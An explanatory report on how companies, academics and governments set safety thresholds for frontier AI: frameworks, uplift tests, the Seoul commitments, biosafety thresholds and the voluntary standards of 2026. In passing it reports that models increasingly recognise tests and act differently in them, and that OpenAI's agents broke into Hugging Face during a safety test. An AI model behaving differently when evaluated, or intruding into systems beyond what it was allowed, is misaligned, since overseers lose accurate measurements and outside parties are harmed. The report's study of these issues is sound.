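# How companies, academics and governments set safety standards for frontier AI

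## Frontier safety frameworks and who has a say in them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. In July 2023, the White House document *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* set the threshold at models more powerful than GPT-4 or Claude 2, but newer systems have long since surpassed both. Developers, the companies that build frontier models, manage the most serious dangers of their products largely through rules they write themselves.

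Developers set out those rules in frontier safety frameworks, their published policies on how they test for severe risks and what they do when they find them. Severe risks are those of large-scale harm, such as mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The policies differ in scope and strictness, but most have the same basic structure.

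### What a framework contains

A framework starts from a list of risks. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and highly autonomous models. The last category usually includes automated AI research, because a model that speeds up AI research could lead to other dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. Some lists are quite different. Google DeepMind's includes large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs, while the one from Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

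For each risk, the developer then describes a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve policies by an independent group that evaluates AI models, collects many of these definitions. A model reaches Amazon's threshold for CBRN weapons if it would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy one. Magic, a smaller company that builds coding models, sets its cyber threshold at a model that cuts an expert attacker's costs for finding new software flaws, or for breaking critical infrastructure, at least tenfold. Most definitions are based on uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from using a model, compared with the other tools available. OpenAI measures uplift for novices against the tools available in 2021, while Amazon measures uplift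 against public research and existing tools such as internet search.

Developers run evaluations to learn whether a model has reached a threshold. Some are sets of expert questions. In an uplift trial, novices work on part of a dangerous task with the model's help, and researchers judge how much it helped. Red-teamers, often specialists in biology or computer security, look for ways to misuse the model or get round its restrictions. Testers also have to draw out everything the model can do, since a badly prompted model looks safer than it is. This has become harder because, according to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them.

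The next part of a framework covers safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk, such as filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use the model, or protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The last part sets the conditions for halting release or development. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Similarly, under Meta's framework, the company will not release a model that it rates as high risk, and it will stop developing a critical one that it cannot make safe.

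### From a test result to a safeguard

A framework works through if-then commitments, in which the developer commits to applying stated protections if a model reaches a stated threshold. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR's *Published company policies* dates to May 2025 contained a typical one.

The policy set a threshold, CBRN-3, for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them. For example, Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by running uplift trials with novices, measuring how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on a public set of biology questions. A model below the threshold could be released under Anthropic's ordinary protections, ASL-2, while one that reached it needed ASL-3, a stricter standard for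 guarding the weights and controlling use. The release has to wait until the new protections are ready, and the developer then normally assesses the remaining risk before releasing the model.

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the protections on new models during 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. The companies acted on unresolved doubt rather than a positive finding, and they added tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. This is a cautious way to apply a threshold, but it leaves the company to judge how much doubt is enough.

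### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a stated level of expected harm above which a risk counts as unacceptable, whereas CBRN-3 describes what a model can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer resolves never to release a model whose misuse would add more than one expected death a year. Its experts estimate that a new model would create a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 20,000 people. That comes to two expected deaths a year, so the model fails. If safeguards cut the chance to 1 in 40,000, the expected toll would fall to half a death a year, and the model would pass even though its capabilities had not changed.

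The invented example also shows why developers prefer capability thresholds. A laboratory can test whether a model gives a novice useful instructions, but not how many people want to carry out an attack, how many of them would succeed, or how many people they would kill. Bengio and colleagues note that aviation and nuclear power use explicit quantitative risk thresholds and that frontier frameworks typically do not. In their 2025 update, they add that many frameworks never explicitly link a capability to its likely effects in the world, so the level of risk a company accepts is implicit in its choice of response.

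California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework, partly defines a risk threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law gives no figure for how likely it must be.

The terms companies use blur the distinction further. Meta writes of "risk thresholds" but defines them by the uplift a model gives towards a particular attack, which makes them closer to capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's first CBRN level combines uplift with "expected harm at severe scale", but gives no number. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, requires its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. That figure measures how well a safeguard works, but gives little information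 about what the model could do, or how much harm would follow, if someone got past it.

### From the White House to Seoul

The companies' early promises contained no thresholds. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to red-team their models for biological, cyber and other dangers, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, to protect unreleased weights, and to report publicly on what their models could do. The White House presented the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations. But as Ee and O'Brien noted at the time in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, the commitments did not explain how red-team results would affect a decision to deploy. A company could run every test it had promised, find something alarming,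 and still release the model without breaking its word.

In 2023 METR proposed the idea of a policy that ties test results to protections in advance, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. The British government was then preparing an international summit on AI safety and had encouraged developers to publish their policies before it. On 27 October the government issued a companion guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which sets out nine kinds of safety practice. The first, "responsible capability scaling", is close to a blueprint for a framework. Under it, a developer assesses the risks, sets thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not in place.

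The guide recommends thresholds clear enough that observers with the same information can agree on whether a model has met them. Developers should also set lower "buffer" thresholds so that they do not overshoot the serious ones, and consult outsiders, including government authorities, when they set thresholds. The UK government justified this consultation by citing externalities, the effects of a company's choices on people outside it. Companies should tell the authorities when a model meets a threshold, and again before they deploy it. None of this was compulsory. The government described the guide as a menu and considered the companies best placed to judge which items applied to them.

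At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia turned these ideas into a joint promise. Each agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and four more companies joined later. The policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promises to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It must explain how it chose them and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It must also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model at all.

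The Seoul text is looser about outside influence. Companies should define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including, "as appropriate", the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. They should also share details too sensitive to publish with these parties, again as appropriate. They promise to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing risks and the framework itself. The text gives nobody the power to reject a threshold as too lax. A company may base its thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, or other factors such as its safeguards, so it can meet the commitment to define "intolerable" risk without stating how much risk it would tolerate.

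At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, including when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Seoul thus allowed for both limits set by each company and common limits set by states.

### Twelve policies compared

By December 2025 twelve developers had published frameworks, more than half of them during that year. METR checked each policy for nine elements.

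| Element | Policies with it | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing that draws out full capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
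| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 | none |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | none |

Six policies have all nine: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. The others mostly lack the parts that would burden a company most. Every developer promises safeguards and accountability in some form, but only those six set conditions for halting both development and deployment, although the Seoul text covers both. Cohere, one of the original signatories, sets no conditions for halting either.

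METR's comparison gives a company a tick for each element its framework contains, however weak the element. xAI counts as having thresholds, for example, but one of them only requires a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test of whether models lie under pressure.

The latest full count is still twelve companies with frontier safety frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues list the same twelve. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories are not among them. At the time of the count, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six of the eight as having no framework, including the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

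The documents have changed a good deal since. Anthropic issued a third version of its policy in February 2026 and reached version 3.4 later that year. It also published a separate compliance framework to satisfy SB 53. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of company ratings by an advocacy group, finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have fuller frameworks than before. It also finds that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clarity about who makes the decision.

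### Who takes part

Developers write the frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Leading developers also fund the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit where they agree on safety practices, including how to set thresholds. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it five days after the White House announcement. METR tests models, advises companies drafting frameworks and compares the frameworks they produce. Researchers at universities and institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI develop methods for assessing risk and criticise how companies use them.

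The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models and researches their risks. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces this campaign. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the abbreviation CAISI is still common. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates models for dangers to national security such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and helps industry write voluntary standards, but its listed tasks do not include approving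 companies' thresholds.

Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that no established mechanism existed for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Experts can help estimate the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, but deciding whether to take that chance is a different sort of judgement, because the company earns the revenue from a release while much of the danger falls on people who had no part in the decision. People disagree about who should decide how much severe risk is acceptable. Some would leave the decision to developers, who know their models best. Others would let developers write the rules but have public bodies verify them, and others want governments to set the limits.

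## How outside experts and governments shape a framework

Developers take advice on their frameworks from biologists, security researchers, academics and government officials. These advisers can contribute when a company chooses which risks to cover, builds scenarios of how the harm could happen, words its thresholds, designs its tests, judges its safeguards, and revises the text. At every stage, the company decides whom to ask and how to use their advice.

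### Choosing risks and wording thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how the forum's members decide which dangers a framework should cover. They look for four features: the model must add to the danger beyond what existing tools allow, the harm must be severe and widespread, there must be a credible path to that harm, and the harm must be sudden or irreversible. Developers discuss possible dangers with academics, governments and other companies, and some consult specialists in fields that their frameworks do not yet cover.

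Governments have useful experience to offer because they already rank disasters by severity. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds in damage. A company can borrow such a scale, but it still decides which risks to cover. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers nuclear and radiological weapons, whereas Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers only chemical and biological ones.

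The company then builds scenarios through threat modelling, a method from computer security and national security. Analysts work out who might misuse a model and trace each step from the model to the harm. They can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI might help cause it, or start with a model's abilities and ask what someone could do with them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining the two approaches. Companies do some of this work in-house, commission studies from outsiders, and hold workshops and tabletop exercises in which participants play out an attack.

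Outside specialists know where real attacks tend to fail. A microbiologist may see that a protocol which looks complete leaves out skills that people learn only in a laboratory. Officials may know which groups are trying to obtain a weapon, and much of that information is secret. Companies also learn from one another. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Because that agreement is between companies, academics and officials mostly have to rely on other routes, such as conferences and partnerships with individual developers.

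Companies derive their thresholds from scenarios. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, and sets its "critical capability level" at the smallest set of abilities a model would need for one of them to be possible. An expert who showed that attackers nearly always get stuck at a particular step might change which abilities belong in that set. Under the Seoul commitments, each company chooses which "trusted actors" to consult about its thresholds.

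### Designing tests, judging safeguards and revising the text

Outside evaluators know how to get the best performance out of a model, and domain specialists can tell whether its answers would work in practice. Government institutes also see models from several companies, while a developer knows only its own in depth. The institutes have begun to pool what they have learned, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first shared guidance from a network of institutes in nine countries and the European Union. Developers can still design their tests differently, and they decide what the results mean. At Meta, for example, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model its risk level.

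Once a company has built its safeguards, outsiders can help most by attacking them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) employs specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to trick or manipulate models. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which these specialists find weaknesses and help to fix them. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, the companies reported on this work in October 2025, and CAISI also took part. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Outside advice probably has its most visible effect at this stage, since a working attack is hard for a company to dispute.

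Outside experts' advice on protecting a model's weights may come in a document. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defined its security levels by reference to a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Google decided which level each dangerous capability required. RAND's researchers had warned that their detailed benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

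The company then must judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this judgement combines the model's capabilities, the expected strength of the safeguards, and society's resilience. Governments know much more than developers about resilience, such as how quickly a health service would notice an outbreak or how well a power company could recover from an attack. But the company makes the decision. At Meta, the same two executives can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release.

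Companies revise their frameworks as models and evidence change. Meta promises a review at least once a year, and its Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for the updates, supervised by the Chief AI Officer. Google DeepMind reviews its framework "periodically". Outsiders can comment on a published version, as METR and others do, and hope that the company addresses their criticism in the next one.

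### The biosafety threshold of May 2025

The best-documented case of companies working out a threshold with outside experts is the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a short brief on when a model's biological abilities call for closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards. The brief drew on discussions among the forum's member companies and the wider biosafety community. The forum identifies the participants only as people from academia, industry and government, without saying which universities were represented or whether the officials worked in health, defence or intelligence.

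The forum considered four kinds of threshold. Like most developers, it preferred capability thresholds to risk thresholds because capabilities are easier to measure than risks. A compute threshold, which limits the processing power used in training, is easy to measure but a poor guide to what a model can do. An outcome-based threshold is defined by how much the model would help someone carry out a particular attack. This ties the test to real harm, but realistic scenarios are difficult to write.

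It found that six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had adopted slight variations on one threshold, which it called "non-expert uplift". A model crosses this threshold if it could help people with little scientific training get much further towards obtaining, making or using a biological weapon than they could with other resources. The help might be specialist knowledge, instructions or troubleshooting, as long as it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time an attacker needs.

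Some dangerous knowledge is already available elsewhere, so measuring uplift excludes what an attacker could have learned without the model. If a threshold were based only on what a model knows, any model that had learned the contents of a microbiology textbook might meet it.

The threshold also has to specify an attacker, because the same help is more useful to some people than to others. A basic explanation of laboratory methods may help a novice but not someone with a doctorate, while a tool for designing gene-editing experiments might help only the person with the doctorate. The forum chose unskilled attackers because they were the only group on which its members fully agreed. Starting with them also makes practical sense, because if a lack of skill stops most would-be attackers, a model that supplies the skill could greatly increase the number of people able to cause mass casualties.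 Several members also have thresholds for trained scientists or state programmes, which the forum expects to need more work.

Crossing the threshold does not show that an attack is likely. Someone with excellent instructions still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials, and may fail to get them. The forum therefore recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards.

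No single test can show that a model has crossed the threshold. The forum lists five abilities that would be strong signs if the model performs the tasks much better than other available resources. It also suggests methods that could provide the evidence.

| Ability | Methods that can provide evidence |
|---|---|
| Generating or assessing ideas for biological threats with expert-level reasoning | Red-teaming with biosafety experts, uplift studies |
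| Helping to acquire materials and equipment | Uplift studies |
| Helping to design and formulate a weapon, for example by troubleshooting | Uplift studies |
| Helping to release or deploy a weapon | Uplift studies |
| Carrying out biological research autonomously | Benchmarks, representative laboratory tasks |

Developers should consider the results together, because abilities can reinforce each other. But the forum could not say which combination of results would be conclusive. If a model did well on a benchmark but badly in an uplift study, two careful companies could reach opposite conclusions.

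The meaning of "significant" uplift is also unsettled. Every company uses this word or a similar one, such as "meaningful" or "material", but testers can't tell from any of these words how large an effect to look for. The forum accepts that companies have to use their own judgement and that this makes their results harder to compare. It suggests they try to agree on a definition.

Another problem is choosing the baseline, the tools against which a company measures the model's help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 novices can complete a set of laboratory tasks with the internet resources of 2023, 25 can with everything publicly available today, and 30 can with a new model. The model adds 20 successes against the 2023 baseline and 5 against today's. A company using today's baseline might find no significant uplift, even though three times as many novices can complete the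 tasks as in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's later report on risk taxonomy calls this "risk creep", in which small increases in risk from many models add up to a large one. A company using the 2023 baseline might instead restrict a model that adds little to what attackers can already get. The Forum left the choice of baseline open in both documents.

Even with a definition and a baseline, developers would have to work out how performance on a test translates into real-world risk. That depends partly on protections outside AI, such as controls on who can buy dangerous materials. Biosafety specialists and officials know these protections better than an AI company does, so their advice could matter a good deal.

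It is harder to tell how much the discussions affected the threshold itself. The six companies had already published their own versions, which the forum collected in an appendix, so the brief recorded an existing agreement. The discussions may have helped clarify that agreement and probably helped identify what it lacked, but the forum did not publish what any participant proposed.

### How Meta and Google DeepMind describe outside advice

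The second version of Meta's framework describes workshops in which experts, "including external subject matter experts where relevant", look for new catastrophic outcomes and new ways they could happen. If they find any, Meta designs tests for them and may consult outsiders again. Meta also brings outside experts into red-teaming "when appropriate", once a model has reached a certain level of cyber, chemical or biological skill.

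Most of these phrases leave the choice to Meta. The exception is in a footnote, where the company writes that for certain catastrophic risks its workshops "will necessarily include working with government officials", who have the knowledge needed for a proper assessment. Meta does not think it could assess some of the risks in its own framework without government help.

Google DeepMind's framework, whose version 3.1 appeared in April 2026, relies more on the company's own staff to identify risks. It draws on internal lists of risks, internal expertise and "relevant external research", so outside knowledge may enter at this stage through published work rather than meetings. Later, when a model reaches an "alert threshold", an early warning that it may be approaching a critical level, the company assesses how close it is, "involving internal and external experts as needed". Version 3.1 also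 introduced "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that could appear before a model reaches a critical level, and it uses almost the same wording about involving experts there.

Google DeepMind is less definite than Meta about involving governments. It writes that "where appropriate" it "may engage" outside actors, including governments, to inform how it develops and releases models, but this wording doesn't require it to consult any government.

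The two frameworks also differ in how clearly they assign the decision. Meta assigns it to two named executive positions. Google DeepMind's criteria for accepting a risk mostly begin with "we assess", and the company acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new capability levels but says the governance section is thin and the framework still relies on internal judgement. Meta's framework makes it easier to identify who is responsible, but it gives outsiders no more power, since an expert who thinks a model is too dangerous can only try to persuade the two executives.

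### What companies disclose about their advisers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, guidance that followed the Seoul summit, recommends that companies use their frameworks to give the reasons for their thresholds and disclose, "as appropriate", how external experts or home governments contributed to those thresholds. It also asks them to describe, "if applicable", how outside actors helped develop the framework as a whole. The forum took these recommendations and their qualifications largely from the Seoul commitments.

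Such disclosure would help readers judge a threshold. A limit that came from specialists who have watched novices struggle in a laboratory deserves more confidence than one that company staff wrote from general knowledge. Readers would also want to know whether the specialists recommended a stricter limit and the company rejected it.

Meta partly answers the request. It explains its criteria for including a risk and reports that "governments, external experts, and the wider AI community" informed its threat modelling. It adds that experts disagree considerably about how AI capabilities will develop and how soon, but in that passage it does not connect the disagreement to any particular threshold. Meta is more concrete about testing, promising to publish a preparedness report for each closed or open release of a frontier model and to describe what access internal and external evaluators had.

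Google DeepMind lists documents that informed its framework, including the British government's 2023 guide, METR's work, FMF reports and the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers can look these up to see what the company might have borrowed. The company has been less specific about the experts it worked with. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), announcing version 3.0 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that it built on collaborations with experts "across industry, academia and government". The FMF described its biosafety discussions in much the same way.

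Companies have good reasons to withhold some details of these consultations. An attacker could use a detailed account of why a biologist thought one step more dangerous than another. Meta keeps parts of its threat scenarios private for security reasons. Officials may have relied on classified information, and some experts will speak frankly only in private. A company can still name the institutions it consulted and say in general terms what it changed as a result.

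Readers cannot tell from public documents whether outside advice changed a threshold. For example, in May 2025 one of Meta's biological scenarios described small groups of attackers with low or moderate skill who acquire enough "scientific and operational capabilities" for complex work. The matching scenario in the second version mentions only scientific capabilities, and a separate one covers attackers who increase the impact of an otherwise weak attack. An outside expert may have suggested the change, Meta's staff may have thought of it, or it may have followed from the company's experience of testing its models.

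Similar wording across companies does not show who influenced whom. Meta's four criteria for including a risk closely resemble the four features in the FMF's report, but the forum compiled that report from its members' frameworks, including Meta's. The ideas could have come from Meta, from the forum, or from people who advise several companies. To trace the influence, a reader would need the draft that the experts saw, their comments, and the company's reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. Companies don't have to publish these records, whereas American federal agencies making a rule usually have to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to the important ones.

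### The academic channel

Academics were advising developers before any frontier safety framework existed. In spring 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The researchers invited 92 experts, and the 51 who replied each rated 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do.

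On average, respondents agreed with every statement. About 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test for dangerous capabilities, allow outside audits, restrict how people use the model, and red-team it. Several of these practices appeared in the White House commitments that July and later became normal parts of frameworks.

The survey is good evidence that specialists widely supported the practices at the time. It is weaker evidence that academics caused companies to adopt them, since the respondents included company employees and some companies already followed the practices. Respondents also agreed on the practices without having to agree on how dangerous a model would have to be before a company stopped. Much of that harder question remained open after the biosafety discussions two years later.

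Companies also fund some of the research they later use. In October 2023, the founding companies of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and several philanthropic donors announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers, especially those developing new ways to evaluate and red-team models. These grants can affect a framework even if the researchers never formally advise a company. For example, if a researcher develops a better test of how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, developers can use it to decide whether a model has crossed their thresholds. However, it is unclear how independent researchers can be when AI companies help fund their work.

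Industry also influences academia. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a report linked to an international meeting of AI safety scientists in May 2026. Its steering committee included the FMF's Chris Meserole, academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and an official from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The members took part as individuals, but a committee like this gives the same people a chance to shape both the research agenda and the industry practices that draw on it.

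### The government channel

Developers accept that some decisions about thresholds are not purely technical. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in June 2025 that deciding how much risk to accept in return for AI's benefits requires public debate and suitable governance structures. Google DeepMind had written in February 2025 that choosing the right thresholds would need input from broader society, including governments. So far, governments have mostly provided that input as advice.

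The AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its plans in October 2026 in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. In a speech the month before, the Prime Minister had committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. AISI argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices companies use to manage its risks. It is particularly concerned about risks that appear during development, before a company has anything to release.

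AISI plans to identify the technical practices that companies most urgently need and develop them with industry and other governments. It can draw on three years of testing frontier models and on its work with its American counterpart. Once companies have tried these practices, the practices could inform formal technical standards, perhaps including those of a planned industry standards body. Three developers are planning that body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. But AISI states that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers, so a company can leave a recommendation it dislikes out of its framework.

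This approach suits an institute that needs the companies' cooperation. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. If it demanded too much, it might lose access and the knowledge that makes its advice useful. This dependence could also make it cautious about criticising a threshold in public.

British ministers have kept the option of going further. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day as AISI's plan, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. The government also planned to examine how companies might report serious incidents and near misses. In November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee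 listed gaps in Britain's approach in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It put first the need to define harms and acceptable risks, then the lack of statutory powers over access to models.

The American government has also negotiated with AI companies. In *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, Stan (2026) reported in July that officials were discussing release standards with developers after an executive order in June. By October the White House and several leading companies had issued a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes this voluntary document as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

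## The case for standards set by the companies

President Trump and six technology companies signed the Joint Commitment on 29 September 2026. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. This is the basic idea of self-regulation, in which an industry writes and enforces its own rules without a legal duty to do so. Supporters of self-regulation include company executives, the Trump administration and outside analysts such as Londono.

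### What developers know and how fast they can act

A developer sees a frontier model before anyone else. Its staff know how they trained it, can test it during training, and can compare it with unreleased versions. Trump argued on the day of the signing that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because they are so complex, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

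Developers also have the people and computers that serious testing requires. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, wrote in July that a body able to test the most powerful models would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract "world-class technical talent" and pay for large-scale testing (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). A public agency would have to compete with the companies for the same specialists.

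But a company that knows about a danger first may not act on it. In 2026, during a safety test, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. Duball cites a New York Times investigation, based on company emails, which found that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months earlier. OpenAI had the in-house expertise that supporters of self-regulation expect, but that expertise did not prevent the accident.

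A stronger argument is that companies can act quickly. A company can amend its framework as soon as its managers agree, and Anthropic went from version 3 to version 3.4 of its policy within a year. A company can act on a single model even faster. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. No regulator had to gather evidence or hold a hearing first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". However, a company can loosen a rule just as quickly, and its competitors may give it reasons to.

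Legislatures are much slower. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that advances in AI had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by a House task force, and that consensus was "elusive". With Congress deadlocked, supporters could argue that the alternative to voluntary rules in autumn 2026 was no new federal rules. But this argument depends on the politics of the moment. Trump opposed federal legislation, so he helped to create the gap that the voluntary rules were meant to fill. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and several groups are already promoting AI bills.

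Supporters also believe that companies have good commercial reasons to be careful. Trump said that "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" and that they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). One company's accident can damage the reputation of all of them, and the public is already uneasy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further, saying there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety".

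That is probably true of small failures that annoy customers. It is less convincing for severe risks, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a hypothetical company worth $500 billion caused $2 trillion of damage, other people would bear at least three-quarters of the cost. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, similarly told reporters that a race between developers was driving unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people", and that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the harm.

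Some executives who support company standards do not consider them sufficient. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Joint Commitment "a start". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He sees company standards as a stopgap until the government acts.

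### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The more ambitious of the two main arrangements of 2026 began with an essay Hassabis published on 14 July. He proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers in the United States. Developers would at first share their models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The body would write benchmarks for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity (SiliconANGLE, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, 2026). If it found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development (Semafor, *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight*, 2026).

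Hassabis's rivals praised the idea, including Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had begun discussing a joint body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together. By 24 September the joint body had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

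A Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting, by 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives the authority four proposed tasks:

- supporting tests by third parties before a company deploys a model
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors and the organisations that employ them.

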